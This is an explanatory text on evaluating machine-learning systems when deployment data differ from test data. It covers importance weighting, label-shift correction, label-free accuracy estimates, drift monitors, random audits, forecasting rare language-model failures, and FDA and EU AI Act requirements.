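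| Ask the volunteers to hide their phones, and tell them which attempts worked | Finds 35% of phones by the third round |

The second result matters most because it means the detector mainly recognises the track or the cars. Blacking out the windscreen, a version of the background-only check for radar images, shows that the rest of the picture contains enough information to do this. The 98% is therefore worthless as an estimate of how many phones the detector will find on real roads. Testing at new road sites could not have revealed this, because those pictures contained no phones. The company has to collect new pictures, with volunteers who drive on ordinary roads and toss a coin before each pass to decide whether to hold a phone.

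Test designers also have to decide which conditions to film. Three kinds of light, three of weather, three types of vehicle and three camera heights make 81 combinations. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe combinatorial testing, which covers every combination of a few conditions at a time rather than of all of them. Nine well-chosen recordings are enough to include every pair, such as a lorry at night or fog with a high camera. This is a reasonable way to reduce filming if failures come from one or two conditions, but it could miss a failure that occurs only with a lorry, fog and darkness together.

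Suppose the new detector finds 85% of phones and flags 1% of other drivers. Of 100,000 drivers, 500 are holding phones, so it produces 425 correct alarms and 995 false ones. About 70% of the drivers it flags are not holding phones. The council can still use the detector, but only if someone checks every picture before sending a fine. The council also needs to repeat the fourth rehearsal with the new detector, because volunteers may find different ways to hide a phone from it. Like the spam game of Dalvi and colleagues, the rehearsal would estimate what determined people can do, but not how many drivers will try to hide their phones.

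### Changes that nobody thinks of

The procedure finds only the changes that someone thought of, and nobody can tell from the list how many others are missing. The council's team might list fog and tinted windscreens but not a new phone that folds up to look like a wallet. Few developers of spam filters in 2002 would have thought to test them on adverts for playing cards showing wanted Iraqis. Asking people with different jobs makes the list longer, since a technician who cleans the cameras will think of problems that a programmer would not.

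Time-ordered and group-held-out tests depend less on the designer's ability to imagine what will change. Haque and colleagues did not have to guess what malware writers would do after 2014, because the later apps already reflected it. If the company had several years of pictures from many sites, such a test would include even those changes in cars, phones and streetlights that nobody had noticed. But if the pictures ended the summer before the first winter with folding phones, the test could not cover that winter.

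## Estimating and monitoring performance after deployment

The council's cameras would eventually photograph the folding phones that no earlier test could include. A system in use keeps receiving inputs from the deployment distribution Q, but usually without the correct answers. Its owners may have to pay people to check cases, wait months for an outcome, or do without the answers. What they can learn from unlabelled inputs depends on what they assume about how Q differs from the test distribution P.

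### Reweighting an old test

Under covariate shift, the right answer for each input stays the same, so an old test set is still useful. Importance weighting counts each test example more or less heavily according to how common inputs like it have become:

error under Q = the average, over examples from P, of w(x) × (1 if f(x) is wrong, 0 if it is right),

where w(x) is the probability of input x under Q divided by its probability under P.

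For example, a camera system might misjudge 2% of daytime pictures and 12% of night ones. If its test set has 9,000 daytime pictures and 1,000 night ones, its test error is 3%. If half the pictures in use are taken at night, each night picture gets a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each daytime picture gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted error is 7%. This estimate is less precise than one would expect from 10,000 pictures, because the 1,000 night pictures now carry half the total weight. By a common rule of thumb, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), the 10,000 weighted pictures give about as much precision as 3,600 unweighted ones.

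The weights were easy to find here because only the light had changed. When each case has hundreds of measurements, developers often train a second classifier to tell test inputs from new ones. If it trains on equal numbers of both and gives an input an 80% chance of being new, that input's weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A few very large weights can dominate the result, so developers may cap them. This makes the estimate steadier but undercounts the conditions whose share has grown most.

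Reweighting fails if the test set has no night pictures, because calculating their weight would require dividing by zero and there are no night errors to multiply by it. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, therefore require that every input possible in use was also possible in the test. Reweighting only the daytime pictures would give an estimated error of 2%, whatever the error at night.

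### Working back from the share of alarms

Label shift, a change in the share of each class, needs a different correction. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, showed how to recover the new shares from the model's own output. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate flags a share 0.90b + 0.05(1 − b) of all cases when the base rate is b. Solving for b gives

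base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

If the detector now flags 14% of cases, the base rate is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 10.6%. With more than two classes, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had published a forerunner of the method in 1966.

The detector can be inaccurate as long as it flags the classes at different rates. With 1,000 new cases, the margin of error is about 2 points for the 14% and about 2.5 points for the base rate. A poor detector with 30% sensitivity and a 20% false-positive rate would give a margin of about 25 points for the base rate, because dividing by the difference between those rates, 0.1, multiplies the sampling error by ten. The training data must also include every class that occurs in use.

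The formula sometimes gives an impossible result, which can show that its assumption is false. If the detector flagged 3% of a very large number of cases, the formula would give a base rate of −2.4%, so the false-positive rate must have fallen. But the result can also be plausible when the assumption is false. When COVID-19 caused the Epic alarm to flag many more patients as septic, the formula would have given a higher rate of sepsis, even if many of the extra alarms were false.

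### Three explanations for the same alarms

Suppose the detector flagged 9.25% of cases in the test, where the base rate was 5%. At least three changes could have raised the share of cases flagged to 14%.

| What changed | Base rate now | Alarms that are correct | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cases are positive (label shift) | 10.6% | 68% | 5.5% |
| More inputs are of the kind the detector flags (covariate shift) | 7.3% | 49% | 7.7% |
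| A data fault makes more negative cases look positive | 5.0% | 32% | 10.0% |

The second row assumes that a flagged input is as likely to be positive as it was in the test. In the third row, the cases have not changed, but they are being recorded incorrectly. The owners see the same share of alarms in every row, although the proportion of correct alarms ranges from a third to two thirds.

Examining the inputs more closely may rule out some explanations, but Garg and colleagues prove that it cannot determine the classifier's accuracy in general. Two worlds can have the same inputs but different right answers. A method that uses only the inputs must give the same estimate in both, so if the classifier's accuracy differs between them, at least one estimate is wrong. Even with perfect knowledge of P and the new inputs, every label-free estimate therefore relies on an assumption, stated or not,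 that determines how likely each answer is for each input.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) measures how differences between test and deployment data affect systems that answer a request only when they are confident enough. When requests outside the system's scope rose to 30% of the total, the precision of an unchanged system fell to 75.3%. Exact reweighting restored it to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. When the right answers changed but the inputs did not, reweighting had no effect because every weight equals 1. Fresh labels repaired a mild shift of this kind, but only by roughly halving the share of requests the system answered.

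### Estimates from confidence and agreement

Developers need an assumption, but they can look for one that often holds. Garg and colleagues use the model's confidence without assuming that it equals the probability of being correct. They use labelled test data to choose a confidence threshold, so that the share of examples below it equals the error rate. For example, if a model gets 10% of test pictures wrong and its confidence is below 0.7 on 10% of all test pictures, the threshold is 0.7. If its confidence is below 0.7 on 25% of new pictures, the estimated error rate is 25%. The estimate is correct as long as the two shares stay equal, even if the pictures below the threshold are not the ones the model gets wrong.

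*Agreement-on-the-Line* uses several networks and the straight line that often relates their accuracies on old and new data. On the probit scale Φ⁻¹, the line is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b.

Developers can estimate a and b without new labels by measuring how often pairs of networks agree. For ImageNet and its rebuilt version, this method gives a = 0.97 and b = −0.27, so a network with 84% accuracy on the old pictures should get about 76% on the new ones. The line fitted to the actual accuracies gives about 74%. Developers who don't have many networks can save copies of one network at different stages of training and measure how often those copies agree.

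The table gives the average error of each method's accuracy estimate, in percentage points, as *Agreement-on-the-Line* reports it.

| New data | Confidence threshold | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Satellite images from later years | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10.2, another rebuilt test set | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 11.9 | 5.5 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 12.1 | 5.0 |

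An error of one or two points is impressive for a method that uses no new labels. Developers can also get some warning of the agreement method's failures by checking whether the agreement rates lie on a line. On the tissue images, the line explained only 23% of the variation in those rates. However, the slopes for agreement and accuracy matched only for neural networks, not for older kinds of model.

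Both methods struggle with new kinds of cases. When Garg and colleagues tested classifiers on varieties of animal or object missing from the training data, even the better version of their estimator was off by 7 to 18 points on average. Neither method would have exposed the flaw in the legend's tank detector. Networks that had all learned to recognise brightness would agree on the Pentagon's photographs. If those photographs were about as bright or dark as the old ones, the networks would also be as confident as before, and both methods would predict the old perfect score.

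### Detecting drift without measuring harm

Drift detection has the more modest aim of finding out whether new inputs differ from old ones. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared detection methods on sets of small images altered, for example, by adding noise, rotating the pictures or removing examples of one class. The best method ran old and new images through the existing classifier and tested whether the output scores for the two sets followed the same distribution. It detected the simulated shifts 47% of the time with 100 new images and 79% with 10,000. It detected large changes 54% of the time with 20 images, but needed 10,000 to do as well on small changes.

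Detecting a shift does not show that it is harmful. In one experiment, the old images showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The method found a clear difference, but the classifier was as accurate as before. Rabanser and colleagues also found a difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. That difference also seems to have been harmless.

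Comparing inputs cannot reveal a pure concept shift, and even checks designed to detect one can be slow. In *Available Guardrails*, 2,000 monitoring probes detected a 2.5% shift of this kind only 11.3% of the time.

Monitors can also raise false alarms. One that tests 100 features every day at the usual 5% significance level will raise about five alarms a day when nothing has changed. A stricter level reduces false alarms, but with millions of cases even a trivial real difference becomes statistically significant.

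Rabanser and colleagues suggest testing whether a shift is harmful by labelling the new inputs that look least like the old ones and checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, labelling 0.1% to 1% of the sample was enough to distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. This is a sensible way to choose inputs when only a few can be labelled, but it would miss a concept shift that affected inputs resembling the old ones.

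### A changed population or a broken pipeline

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) show in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that the cause of a shift affects both the performance estimate and the remedy. Their main example is a music service whose model predicts which subscribers will not renew. Recorded listening might fall because people are listening less, and then more of them will probably leave. It might also fall because the software failed to match some users to their listening records and filled the gaps with zeros, although those users are as likely to renew as before. The owners may need to retrain the model in the first case, but they need to repair the software in the second.

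The researchers simulated both changes and tried two ways of estimating the model's F1 score. Importance weighting treats the shift as a change in the population. Optimal transport pairs new cases with old ones and keeps the old labels, which makes sense if only the way the data are recorded has changed. The table gives the average size of the estimation error.

| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
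|---|---|---|---|
| People listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records went missing | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method does well when its assumption holds. Otherwise it does worse than assuming that nothing happened.

Leest and colleagues combine the two ideas by using the software's logs, which can record failed matches or the age of a table. They reproduce the fault in old labelled data, then reweight those data for the change in population using features that the fault did not affect. With missing values in the music data, the average error in estimated F1 was 0.07, compared with 0.10 for importance weighting and 0.11 for assuming no change. The combination was usually the best method, but on loan data with missing values, assuming no change gave a slightly better estimate of F1.

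In a twelve-week simulation with five faults, the size of a fault was a poor guide to the damage it did. In week 6, a failure that removed the profiles of many users hardly affected the model, while a change in how the software recorded payment types did more harm. In week 12, updating an outdated activity table would have lowered the F1 score. The method also missed a sharp drop in performance in week 8, when the share of people leaving nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish. Because all the faults were simulated and the main experiments assumed that engineers had already identified them, it is unclear how well the method would work in a real service.

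### Silent trials and late labels

In a silent trial, a system runs on live cases but nobody acts on its output. The trial can reveal faults in the live data that would not show up in archived data, such as laboratory results that arrive an hour later than their timestamps suggest. It also keeps a useful alarm from changing its own test data, because no doctor sees the alarm. In the 2026 comparison of sepsis alarms, Epic's first version ran in the background this way.

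A silent trial cannot show how people will respond once they see the output. Doctors might ignore the alarms, and drivers would have no reason to hide their phones from a camera that never gets them fined. The trial also covers only the period when it runs, and the system's owners still have to wait for the outcomes.

Outcomes often arrive late after launch too. In the music example, each label took 37 days. If the service made 1,000 predictions a day, a fault that began today would affect 37,000 of them before the outcome of the first was confirmed. The earliest labels can also be misleading. A loan that defaults in its third month is labelled at once, while one being repaid on schedule may not get a final label for years, so the loans with known outcomes would include too many defaults. A fairer method is to take every loan from a given month, wait the same length of time for each, and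 count how many have defaulted by then.

### Auditing a random sample

Labelling a random sample of new cases is the most dependable way to measure performance, and a small sample is often enough. In the example where the detector flagged 14% of cases, the owners could check 200 random alarms. They should find that about 136 are correct under label shift, 97 under covariate shift and 64 if there is a data fault. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so 200 labels would normally distinguish the three explanations.

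An audit of only the alarms would not count missed cases. Under label shift, 1.2% of the unflagged cases are positive, so a sample of 200 would contain two or three, too few for a useful estimate. A sample of 5,000 would contain about 60. Auditors can reduce the work by sampling some kinds of case more heavily and correcting for this with importance weights. Importance weighting is most reliable here because the auditors chose the sampling rates and so know the weights exactly. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the same correction before deployment. It samples short sessions at twice the rate of others, then calculates an upper limit on the chance of an unseen kind of failure in the original mix.

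Incident reports cannot replace a random audit. Lin and colleagues discuss California's records of disengagements, which occur when a self-driving car's automated mode is switched off during a test. Companies differ in their routes and testing strategies, so a low count does not show that one car is safer than another. Federal crash reports may contain unverified or duplicate entries and do not give the miles driven. A study of 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars is better evidence because it compares crashes with mileage. But such studies depend on data the company controls, and proving a difference in the rarest and most severe crashes would take hundreds of millions of miles.

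### What can go wrong with retraining

Retraining on recent data after accuracy falls can do harm if the cause is a data fault. If the music service retrains while listening records are missing, the new model will treat zero recorded activity as only weak evidence that someone will leave. Once engineers repair the software, a zero again means that the person has stopped listening, and the new model underestimates the risk that they will leave.

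Recent labels can also pass on the old model's mistakes to the new one. For example, a legitimate email that nobody retrieves from the spam folder stays labeled as spam. The owners should keep some randomly audited cases out of training and use them to compare the two models. Before switching, they can also run the new model beside the old one without acting on the new model's outputs. They can keep the old model in case they need to restore it, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o update.

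### Forecasting failures too rare for a test

A small test can miss serious failures even if P and Q are the same. A failure that occurs once in a million queries will almost certainly not appear in a test of 1,000, but it will occur about 1,000 times in a service that handles a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a test in which none occurred.

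The researchers first measure, for each test query, the probability p that the model would give a harmful answer if asked repeatedly. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but some are larger. The researchers convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high. They then extend the line to much larger numbers of queries.

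For example, suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. Ignoring the minus sign, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On the fitted line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The forecast is therefore that one query in 100,000 will have at least a 1.7% chance of producing a harmful answer.

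Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for up to 90,000 queries. Their forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. Their forecasts are accurate enough to be useful for failures that nobody has yet seen. But the researchers assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that people who try to misuse the model do not adapt to it.

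Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that the forecasts can be badly wrong on real prompts. Using toxic prompts from the public WildChat collection, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. One possible reason is that some kinds of prompt appear in use but are too rare to show up in a small test. The line then describes only the other prompts, so extending it does not predict how the model responds to the rare ones.

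Researchers have proposed training the model itself so that its riskiest cases become easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of examples into a small test set and a large imitation of deployment. This reduced the squared forecast error on new cases by factors of 14 to 60 in a game where the model had to protect a password and in a simulated maze with rare traps. However, the collection presumably needs to include examples of the rare cases, which developers may not have.

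A difference between P and Q can increase the rate of rare failures enormously. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses it to limit how far a shift can raise the false-alarm rate of a detector of machine-written text. The same reasoning applies to any failure rate:

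failure rate under Q ≤ failure rate under P + total variation distance.

Even a distance of 0.001 would allow a failure rate of one in a million to rise to about one in a thousand. The paper also warns that a small sample from deployment cannot establish the distance without further assumptions about the documents.

Developers can estimate the change in failure rate more precisely if only the mix of known conditions changes. Suppose a system fails on 2% of normal traffic and 30% of traffic during an attack. If the share of attack traffic rises from 5% to 20%, the overall failure rate rises by 0.15 × 28, or 4.2 percentage points. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a similar decomposition for systems that alternate between normal periods and crises. It also proves a lower bound, which shows that a tighter analysis could not remove the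 penalty for a changed mix.

### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices that use AI. Normally a manufacturer may need a new authorisation for a significant change to its device, which makes frequent retraining difficult. Under a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer asks the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance. The agency's final guidance, first issued in December 2024, recommends three parts:

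- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The plan is voluntary, and the guidance is not binding. But a manufacturer with an approved plan must follow it, and a change outside the plan may need a new submission. A plan suits changes that the manufacturer can anticipate, such as retraining on images from a new scanner. The manufacturer must also specify beforehand what test result would justify an update.

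Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Their providers must also take account of the place and setting in which people will use them. If a provider tested a detector only on a closed track in June, it would be hard to show that the testing met these requirements.

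Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions, protect the system against manipulation, and limit the risk that a system that keeps learning will train on its own biased output. Article 72 requires providers to plan how they will monitor the system after it goes on the market. They must actively collect and analyse performance data, some of which may come from organisations that use the system. None of the three articles sets a minimum audit size or a maximum loss of accuracy.

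These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.
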